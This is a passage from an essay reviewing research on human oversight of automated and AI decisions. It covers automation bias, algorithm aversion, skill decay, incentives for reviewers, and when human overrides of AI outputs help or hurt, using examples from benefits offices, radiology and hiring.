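Other research finds that people reject automated advice that would have helped them, a tendency called "algorithm aversion". Beck and colleagues describe a 2015 paper in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans overall. Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. According to Shaw and Nave's summary of that work, people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

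A recent experiment found that doctors were averse to AI predictions even when they were as accurate as a standard test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each physician made a diagnosis and treatment decision, received new evidence, and then decided again. Some received an AI prediction, while others received the result of an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick result, and about a third largely ignored the prediction.

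Physicians have years of experience with dipsticks and may have had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy, so some caution was understandable. But those who used the AI's prediction treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not. When they also saw a second signal that added nothing new, they counted the same information twice. In this experiment, these mistakes led them to prescribe more antibiotics. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

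The findings on the Greek teachers and the Danish physicians are compatible. The teachers compared an AI system with a colleague, while the physicians compared one with a familiar test. The teachers also received a finished mark, which was easiest to accept unchanged. The physicians received a piece of evidence that they had to work into their own diagnosis, so ignoring it was easier than using it. No experiment has directly varied how easy the output is to accept, but this difference would explain why some professionals lean toward accepting a system's output and others toward ignoring it.

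### What tips the balance

Seeing a system fail seems to strongly affect how much people rely on it. Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they learned immediately which answers had been wrong. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A caseworker rarely learns which of her refusals were wrong, so she gets little of the experience that might make her wary. Even an obvious failure doesn't always make people wary, since people in the evacuation experiment followed a robot that had just misled them.

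Confidence can make people rely on automation more or less, depending on what they are confident in. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray which found that people relied on automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In their own experiment, pathologists depended less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident when working alone. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI depended on it more. Part of that confidence may have come from the AI, as it apparently did for the puzzle solvers.

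Skill with technology is different from confidence in one's own judgement, and the study of Greek teachers gives no evidence that people who know technology well oversee it best. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as technologically literate, and no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups were uncertain, so the result does not justify keeping young teachers away from the software.

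The kind of task may matter too. The label had a clear effect on humanities teachers but not on science and mathematics teachers, perhaps because humanities teachers are more used to marks that are open to argument. This seems at odds with research on algorithm appreciation, which found that people prefer algorithms on structured tasks. But preferring an algorithm is different from failing to correct one. Someone who does not want to use software to mark essays may still find it hard to say that a particular mark is wrong.

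Time pressure has mixed effects. The pathologists gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. They did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people solve fewer puzzles, though they followed about the same share of wrong answers with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But in the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure made people more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one.

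Telling people that they are accountable may achieve little. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Requiring someone to sign a refusal also imposes accountability from outside, so it may have little effect too.

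### From planted errors to ordinary work

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The teachers earned a 50-cent donation to charity, and no student received the marks they gave. People may take more care in everyday work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their outputs. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. Low motivation probably explains part of the bias in the online experiments.

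That explanation can't account for everything, because the pilots and pathologists were experts working on realistic tasks. A 2017 meta-analysis of medical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. That is serious, but much less dramatic than people accepting three-quarters of wrong answers.

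Errors can also be harder to catch in ordinary work than in experiments. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, and the students in the simulator had gauges that never failed. A caseworker may have to spot a plausible error using an incomplete file. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, tiredness and lack of time could make people rely on AI more, but add that these conditions could also prompt people to judge for themselves.

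Errors are also usually much rarer at work than in experiments. Suppose the benefits office's software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 files, and caseworkers accept 73% of them. The office will send out 73 wrong decisions, or 0.73% of the total, plus any that caseworkers create by changing correct outputs. If the software made mistakes in half the files and caseworkers accepted the same share, the accepted mistakes would make up 36.5% of all decisions. But caseworkers would probably behave differently, because they would soon notice some of so many mistakes. Acceptance rates from experiments with frequent planted errors therefore can't simply be applied to an office where errors are rare.

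Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly in such experiments and at work. Huang and colleagues linked their physicians' answers to administrative records and found that those who ignored the AI prediction also used less technology in their own clinics. But the records cannot show whether the physicians would catch a wrong AI prediction about a real patient.

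## Why attention and skill decline when a system rarely fails

If a benefits office's software makes one mistake in every 1,000 files, a caseworker who reviews 40 files a day will come across one about every five weeks. She has to stay alert through the correct files in between and still know enough about claims to recognise the wrong one. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes both harder.

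### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, described designers who consider human operators unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that she no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than usual.

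Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

Citing vigilance studies published in 1950, Bainbridge argued that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators log readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

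Bainbridge thought a more serious problem was that designers install a computer because it does the job better than operators do, then ask the operators to check it. If the computer considers more factors than they can, and does so faster, they can't verify its decisions as it makes them. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice. Written procedures can't replace that training, because they don't cover every fault, and the operator is there to deal with the faults they leave out. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to engineers, whose attempts to solve such problems through training, procedures and design can also make them worse.

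Some of this does not apply to a caseworker. She can usually put a puzzling file aside for an hour, so she doesn't need to constantly track everything the software is doing. She may also have information the software lacks, which would let her check a system more accurate than she is. But she needs practice as much as the plant operator does. And if she signs one correct refusal after another, she can easily stop reading them, as the operator stops noticing the numbers in her log.

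### Watching for something that rarely happens

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to do several flight-simulation tasks at once, including monitoring an automated system. Participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They had much less trouble when monitoring was their only task. They were therefore able to see the failures, but had turned their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves. That was partly reasonable, since watching a system that works takes time away from other work.

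Experiments on visual search found a related effect. When weapons are rare, people searching bags for them miss a larger share and give up sooner on bags in which they find nothing. Searching quickly saves time on hundreds of harmless bags but makes it easier to miss a weapon.

People also overlook things they haven't been asked to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it. Like the gorilla, the errors that remain in very reliable software may be unexpected as well as rare, because developers tend to fix the familiar ones first.

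These monitoring and search experiments predate current AI systems, and it is uncertain how well their findings apply to these systems. A caseworker's task is harder in one respect, because she can read a wrong but fluent summary closely and still believe it, whereas a failed gauge or a gun in a bag is obvious once someone notices it. But she has to act on each file, so she has more reason to look at it than an operator has to look at a steady gauge.

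### How skill fades

Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, apparently because they shared her worry or simply disliked watching it run.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies her point to office work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. The claim is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of lost skill.

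The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at Polish centres before and after those centres began using AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after the centres began using AI. This suggests that the doctors had become worse at working alone, which is more worrying than a drop in performance while the AI is running.

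However, the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the difference. It also can't separate lost skill from a change of habit. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious patch may still be able to recognise an adenoma, but search less actively when there is no box. A few weeks without AI might correct the habit, while lost skill would need retraining.

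*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much unaided work people need to keep their skill. If the AI fails on a share π of cases, people learn at rate φ and skill erodes at rate γ, the share of cases they must handle themselves is

γ / (φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, people must handle 67% of cases themselves when the AI fails on 5% of cases, and 99% when it fails on 0.1%. For radiology, the paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, so a hospital that followed this advice would have little use for it.

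The estimate is probably too high, because the formula makes learning proportional to how often the AI fails. A radiologist surely also gets some practice from reading scans that the AI would have read correctly. If so, she needs far less unaided work, and something like the short period of manual control in every shift that Bainbridge suggested might be enough. Bainbridge also suggested practice on a simulator, though she pointed out that it can't cover faults nobody has thought of.

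How much the loss of skill matters depends on what the organisation still needs people to do. An office that can wait a day for an engineer to repair its software may not need caseworkers who can process hundreds of claims by hand. But a claimant who appeals needs someone who can decide a claim without the software, and that person may never have done so.

### Why better aids can disappoint

When an aid is more accurate than the person using it, the two together often do worse than the aid would alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, citing among others a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues on highly reliable decision aids. In one of its examples, experienced radiologists diagnosed about 60% of lung scans correctly and an AI system 80%. People still usually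 do better with such an aid than without it.

Inattention can explain why people miss the aid's mistakes, but not why they add their own. According to In-Mind, people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. They also tend to underrate the aid, as the Danish physicians did. Bainbridge described an early case in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

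A reviewer who sometimes spoils correct outputs is more likely to do net harm as the software becomes more reliable. Suppose she corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 1% of correct ones. If the software is right 95% of the time, she corrects three errors in every 100 outputs and adds about one. If it is right 99% of the time, she corrects an average of 0.6 and still adds about one, so her review does net harm even though she is no worse at her job.

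*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. In the experiment, 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without an aid, and the researchers compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. People did not necessarily become less accurate with better aids, since someone who gets half of a large possible benefit may gain more than someone who gets most of a small one.

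Overrating an aid can be worse than underrating it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides her limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. Results improve as the AI does if she judges it correctly, and improve more slowly if she underrates it. If she overrates it, she may cut her effort so much that, over some range, results get worse as the AI improves.

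A reviewer can have the same effect. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of files that go out with errors rises from 1% to 1.5%. If she had still caught 80%, it would have fallen to 0.6%.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how better AI affects people's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés, and gave a randomly selected group of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. An international test had already measured the applicants' ability, so he could check the recruiters' judgments. According to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

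Mollick also says that these recruiters became less skilled at judging for themselves. But 44 résumés seem too few for a professional to lose a skill, so reduced effort is the more likely explanation. His account compares recruiters only with other recruiters, and an employer would also want to know how well the better algorithm would have done alone.

### Paying someone to find rare errors

Putting in less effort can be rational. According to a model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person who would be more accurate than the AI may still accept its answer, because the gain from working out her own is too small to justify the effort. To keep her checking, an employer has to give her enough incentive.

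Suppose the benefits office pays a reviewer only for the errors she catches. Let c be what a check costs her in effort, e the software's error rate and q the chance that she catches an error if there is one. A check finds an error with probability e × q, so she will bother to check only if each catch earns her at least

c / (e × q)

If the office pays £1 for each file she checks and she catches 80% of errors, each catch costs £25 when 5% of files contain an error, and £1,250 when 0.1% do. In this simple version, the cost per catch rises as the software improves because the office still pays £1 per file but she finds fewer errors.

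In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), a paper by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the total cost of getting people to check software's work rises as the software becomes more reliable. Employers usually can't observe how carefully someone checked, so they reward correct final results. But a reviewer who accepts everything from very reliable software will be right nearly every time and collect nearly all the rewards without checking anything.

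Checking raises her chance of a correct result by only e × q, so the reward for each correct decision must again be at least £25 or £1,250. But this time the office pays it on almost every file.

| Error rate | Minimum reward | Cost per file if the office pays for each error caught | Cost per file if the office pays for each correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £25 | £1 | £24.75 |
| 0.1% | £1,250 | £1 | £1,249.75 |

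Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay is proportional to the number of correct results and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/e. This also applies if the employer checks only a random sample, because the software will have got nearly all of those files right too.

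More complicated rewards, such as a large bonus for a perfect record, might cost less. For these, Yin and colleagues prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, that minimum slightly more than doubles as the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while 1/e grows fiftyfold. But the minimum still rises without limit as errors become rarer. The problem disappears if pay depends on planted errors, because the employer decides how often those occur.

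Paying for each error caught would also avoid the problem in theory, but it has practical drawbacks. A reviewer who checks 1,000 files at an error rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of catching no errors and earning nothing, so she will probably want extra pay for the risk. A reward of £1,250 per error also gives her a strong reason to dispute borderline outputs. And the office has to know the error rate to set the reward. If the true rate is half what it believes, a check that costs her £1 will earn her only 50p on average.

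The formula also treats the cost of a check as fixed, although the monitoring and search experiments suggest that it rises as errors become rarer. If the reviewer needs regular breaks to keep catching 80% of errors, and the breaks raise the cost of a check to £2, even an office that pays per catch will spend twice as much on each file.

According to a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, firms may respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar result from 2020, in which an organisation may hold back investment in AI reliability so that its workers keep gathering useful information.

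Bastani and Cachon also find that firms benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. This predictability makes good resolution, in the sense used earlier, easier. If a reviewer knows that all ten of the software's errors are in a particular 50 of the 10,000 files, the error rate in those files is 20%, and the minimum reward for a catch falls from £1,250 to £6.25.

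### When missing rare errors is acceptable

Choosing less reliable software to keep people alert seems counterproductive if the aim is to make fewer mistakes. If software gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 100 wrong decisions remain. Software that is wrong 0.1% of the time would make ten wrong decisions without any review, so claimants are far better off with it even if reviewers have stopped paying attention.

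This is a good reply to the claim that declining vigilance is reason enough to avoid better software. The remaining errors may still matter, depending on how much harm each one does. By the checking rule, at an error rate of 0.1%, a £1 check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile if an error costs more than £1,250. If the rarity of errors cuts the catch rate to 40%, the threshold rises to £2,500. A wrong refusal that costs a claimant £2,000 falls between the two, so whether to check for it depends on how well the reviewer can stay alert. The harm from an error that kills a patient is far above both thresholds, so the check is worthwhile at either catch rate.

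The harm also depends on whether errors happen all at once. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a day. Software that makes one random mistake a day has an error rate of 0.1%, and so does software that works perfectly for 999 days and then gets every claim wrong on the 1,000th. If the appeals team can hear five cases a day, it can keep up with the random mistakes. After the day of failure, some claimants would wait 200 working days for their money. But such a failure is easier to notice. A supervisor who sees refusals jump can stop the letters without reading any file closely.

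Errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. If the software misreads a particular pattern of irregular wages, a claimant with that pattern may be wrongly refused every time she applies, even if the average error rate is very low.

As with DocBot and its doctor, a second check adds little if both checkers miss the same errors. It also adds less if one checker relaxes because the other is there. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. If their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only 6% of hazards. But if the researcher relaxes because she has an assistant, and finds only 50% of hazards herself, together they will miss 15%. That is still better than the 20% she would miss alone, but the benefit of having the assistant has fallen from 14 percentage points to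 5.

Shin's experiments suggest one way people and AI could miss the same things. He gave four language models written descriptions of chest scans that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, the models mentioned the second finding in only 8% to 53% of cases. When he asked for all significant findings, they mentioned it almost every time. A radiologist with the same narrow question in mind might also overlook the second finding, as most radiologists overlooked the gorilla.

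Shin did not test doctors working with these models, and the scan descriptions were artificial, so we don't know how often, if ever, a doctor and a model would miss the same thing. But if both look only at the nodule, multiplying their separate failure rates will underestimate how often they both fail.

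## When a human override improves a decision and when it spoils one

A reviewer's overrides raise accuracy only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors gains 25 correct decisions. If she overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she loses about 48, and accuracy falls to about 92.8%. If she overturns only 2% of them, she loses 19, and accuracy rises to 95.6%.

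A few percent of the correct outputs matter so much because there are 19 of them for every wrong one. In general, if r is the system's reliability, q the share of wrong outputs that she corrects and s the share of correct outputs that she spoils, her overrides raise accuracy when

(1 − r) × q > r × s

With 95% reliable software, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one for her overrides to fix more errors than they introduce. With 99% reliable software, she must be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who overturns half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones is only ten times as likely. A vague feeling that something is off will rarely separate wrong outputs from correct ones well enough.

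The condition also means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right, which is easier to measure. An office can ask an independent caseworker to re-examine only the files she changed, since the others end up as they would have without her. The office doesn't need to know how often the software is wrong. In the example, 57% of the overrides are right if she spoils 2% of correct outputs, but only 34% are right if she spoils 5%. This test doesn't measure how many errors she let through.

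The halfway mark applies only when all mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly approving one, overturning refusals is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of those overrides are right. The halfway mark also depends on there being only two possible answers. If the output is a weekly payment, a reviewer may correctly reject the software's figure but replace it with another wrong one.

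### Who does better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small loss.

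Whether combining people with AI helped depended largely on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, so people spoiled four more of the AI's answers in every 100 than they corrected. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%, so people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers in every 100 than they spoiled.

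Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Making the final decision probably matters too, and people did so in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can improve on her own answers by occasionally accepting one of its answers, but someone who is worse has to defer to it most of the time just to match it, which people are reluctant to do.

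This is a problem for the argument that oversight improves accuracy because, as Bainbridge pointed out, designers often automate a job because a computer does it better than people. However, participants in these experiments usually decided every case while seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas an overseer may leave nearly all outputs unchanged. Only three of the experiments split the work between people and AI in advance. Those showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

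The results also varied widely, partly with the type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Benefit decisions, diagnoses and bail rulings are all choices from a fixed set, so the less favourable result applies to them. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its suggestion, made no significant difference on average.

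The experiments predate most current AI systems. A later synthesis of medical imaging studies, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), found that AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity, the share of actual disease that doctors detect, by 12% in relative terms. That fits the earlier finding that AI helps people do better than they would alone, but it doesn't show that doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

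### Counting the same evidence twice

Doctors often have information about a patient that an image-reading system lacks, so combining their judgment with the system's ought to help. In the August 2026 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

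By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The AI's predictions had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

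Extra information can't harm an ideal reasoner on average, because she can ignore whatever tells her nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to the way radiologists updated their beliefs, which they describe with this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds of disease that the radiologist would give without the AI. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. For someone who updates correctly, b and d are both 1. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

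So the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". This mistake would only waste some of the AI's help, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even when it came partly from features of the X-ray that they had already considered. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect". Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is three times as likely when the patient has the disease as when the patient doesn't. But the prediction is based only on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%. If she treats it as new evidence with a weight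 of 0.26, she will multiply her odds by 3^0.26, or about 1.33, and end up at 25%.

Sometimes she should move her estimate away from the AI's prediction. If the AI usually predicts a 60% chance of disease for shadows like this one, a prediction of 40% is a sign that this one is harmless. But 40% looks high if few patients have the disease, so she may raise her estimate when she should lower it. The radiologists made this mistake when the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%. Seeing its prediction raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

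This is why Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. When the AI is confident, a radiologist may add too little to justify her time. When it is uncertain, she often does better without seeing its prediction.

The conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The researchers calculate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The participants had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and 48% of them did improve with its help. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Practice with feedback might therefore help, although a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

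### When radiologists disagreed with an AI tool

A result from hospitals is more encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and that when they disagreed with it they were right nearly nine times in ten.

The primary study comes from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, where radiologists used Aidoc software to look for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs). Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the study covered 32,501 scans and appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*.

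When the researchers presented their results at a conference in December 2024, the radiologists' record was good but less impressive. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that the radiologists and the software disagreed about 708 scans, or 2.18%. Experts who reviewed those scans sided with the radiologist on 545 (77%) and with the software on 163. Carey's rates of agreement for scans with and without clots also differ slightly from Iversen's, so the researchers may have revised their data or definitions before publication.

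By either figure, the radiologists were right well over half the time when they disagreed with the software, so their reports were more accurate than its outputs. By the 2024 count, they were right about 382 more scans than the software, or 1.2% of the total. The experts reviewed only disagreements, though, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed would count as agreement.

The 2024 figures also show that the experts agreed with radiologists about 85% of the time when the radiologists reported a clot that the software had not flagged, but only about 63% of the time when they dismissed a flag. The dismissals avoided roughly 155 false alarms but missed roughly 90 real clots. If missing a clot is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, the dismissals did more harm than good, even though most of them were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put the death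 rate for pulmonary embolism at over 30% without treatment and under 10% with it, so missing a clot could easily be that much more harmful, at least if the clot is large.

The Northwell result is compatible with the X-ray experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. The Northwell researchers compared radiologists' reports with the software's outputs, while Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists who could see AI predictions with radiologists who could not. Radiologists can be right in most disagreements with a system and still read scans no better than they would have without it. The Northwell study can't show whether this happened, because all its radiologists had access to the software's results.

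Another team, Rothenberg and colleagues, did compare clot detection with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, the AI triage system shortened patients' waits but did not improve radiologists' accuracy or reduce the share of clots they missed. Diagnostic Imaging reports one benefit for accuracy: radiologists with AI detected 86.4% of clinically insignificant clots, compared with 66.7% for those without it.

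Another difference is that the X-ray system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, whereas the Northwell software was less accurate than the radiologists' final reports. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add most when they are better than the AI.

This balance varies between hospital studies. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports with an AI algorithm's outputs for 3,316 patients with suspected clots, and the two disagreed about 95 of them. The reports missed 60 clots and included nine false alarms, while the algorithm missed 23 and gave two false alarms. A hospital that always preferred the report would have spoiled 69 correct outputs and corrected 25 wrong ones. But most of the clots that the radiologists missed were in the smallest arteries, so the difference in harm may be smaller than the difference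 in the number of errors.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found the opposite. An AI tool for finding small lung growths differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, often over a growth's size or location. A specialist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the report in all but two. A radiologist who habitually overrides AI could therefore serve patients well with one product and badly with another.

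### Judging overrides from hospital records

Hospitals don't usually ask experts to re-read every disputed scan, and without those second readings, even a very large set of records may not show whether overrides help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists in another American hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting clots, and analysed 117,063 scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

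The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become too ready to defer to it. The change improved their diagnoses if most of the rejections they stopped making had been wrong, and worsened them otherwise. Death rates stayed about the same after the radiologists began using the AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are a rough measure of diagnostic quality because many other things affect whether a patient survives.

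Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, and experience didn't explain the difference. Unless their patients were very different, the radiologists can't all have been making the best use of the same software.

Radiologists who inspected a moderate share of the AI's alerts agreed with it more often than those who inspected few or many. Those who hovered their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of its positive findings, while those who hovered over 8% or 45% accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was examining it closely. If so, a manager who looked only at override rates could not tell a careful radiologist from one who ignored the software.

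Later scans can't show who was right either. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. On 54% of these new scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients had another scan within that time, and they may have been unusual.

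The evidence from patients' other illnesses is also unclear. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, patients had higher rates of heart and respiratory failure when a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged than when a radiologist rejected one that it had. The radiologists may have found serious clots that the AI missed, or they may have diagnosed clots that weren't there in patients who were very ill for other reasons. Another possibility is that their diagnoses led to more aggressive treatment.

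### Advice from fair and discriminatory systems

Some overrides are meant to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

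The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned professionals who had the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

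The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The professionals rarely deferred to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier described them as largely ignoring the advice.

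The advice still affected gender bias. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals also acted on their own preferences about gender and nationality to the same extent whether or not they had AI advice.

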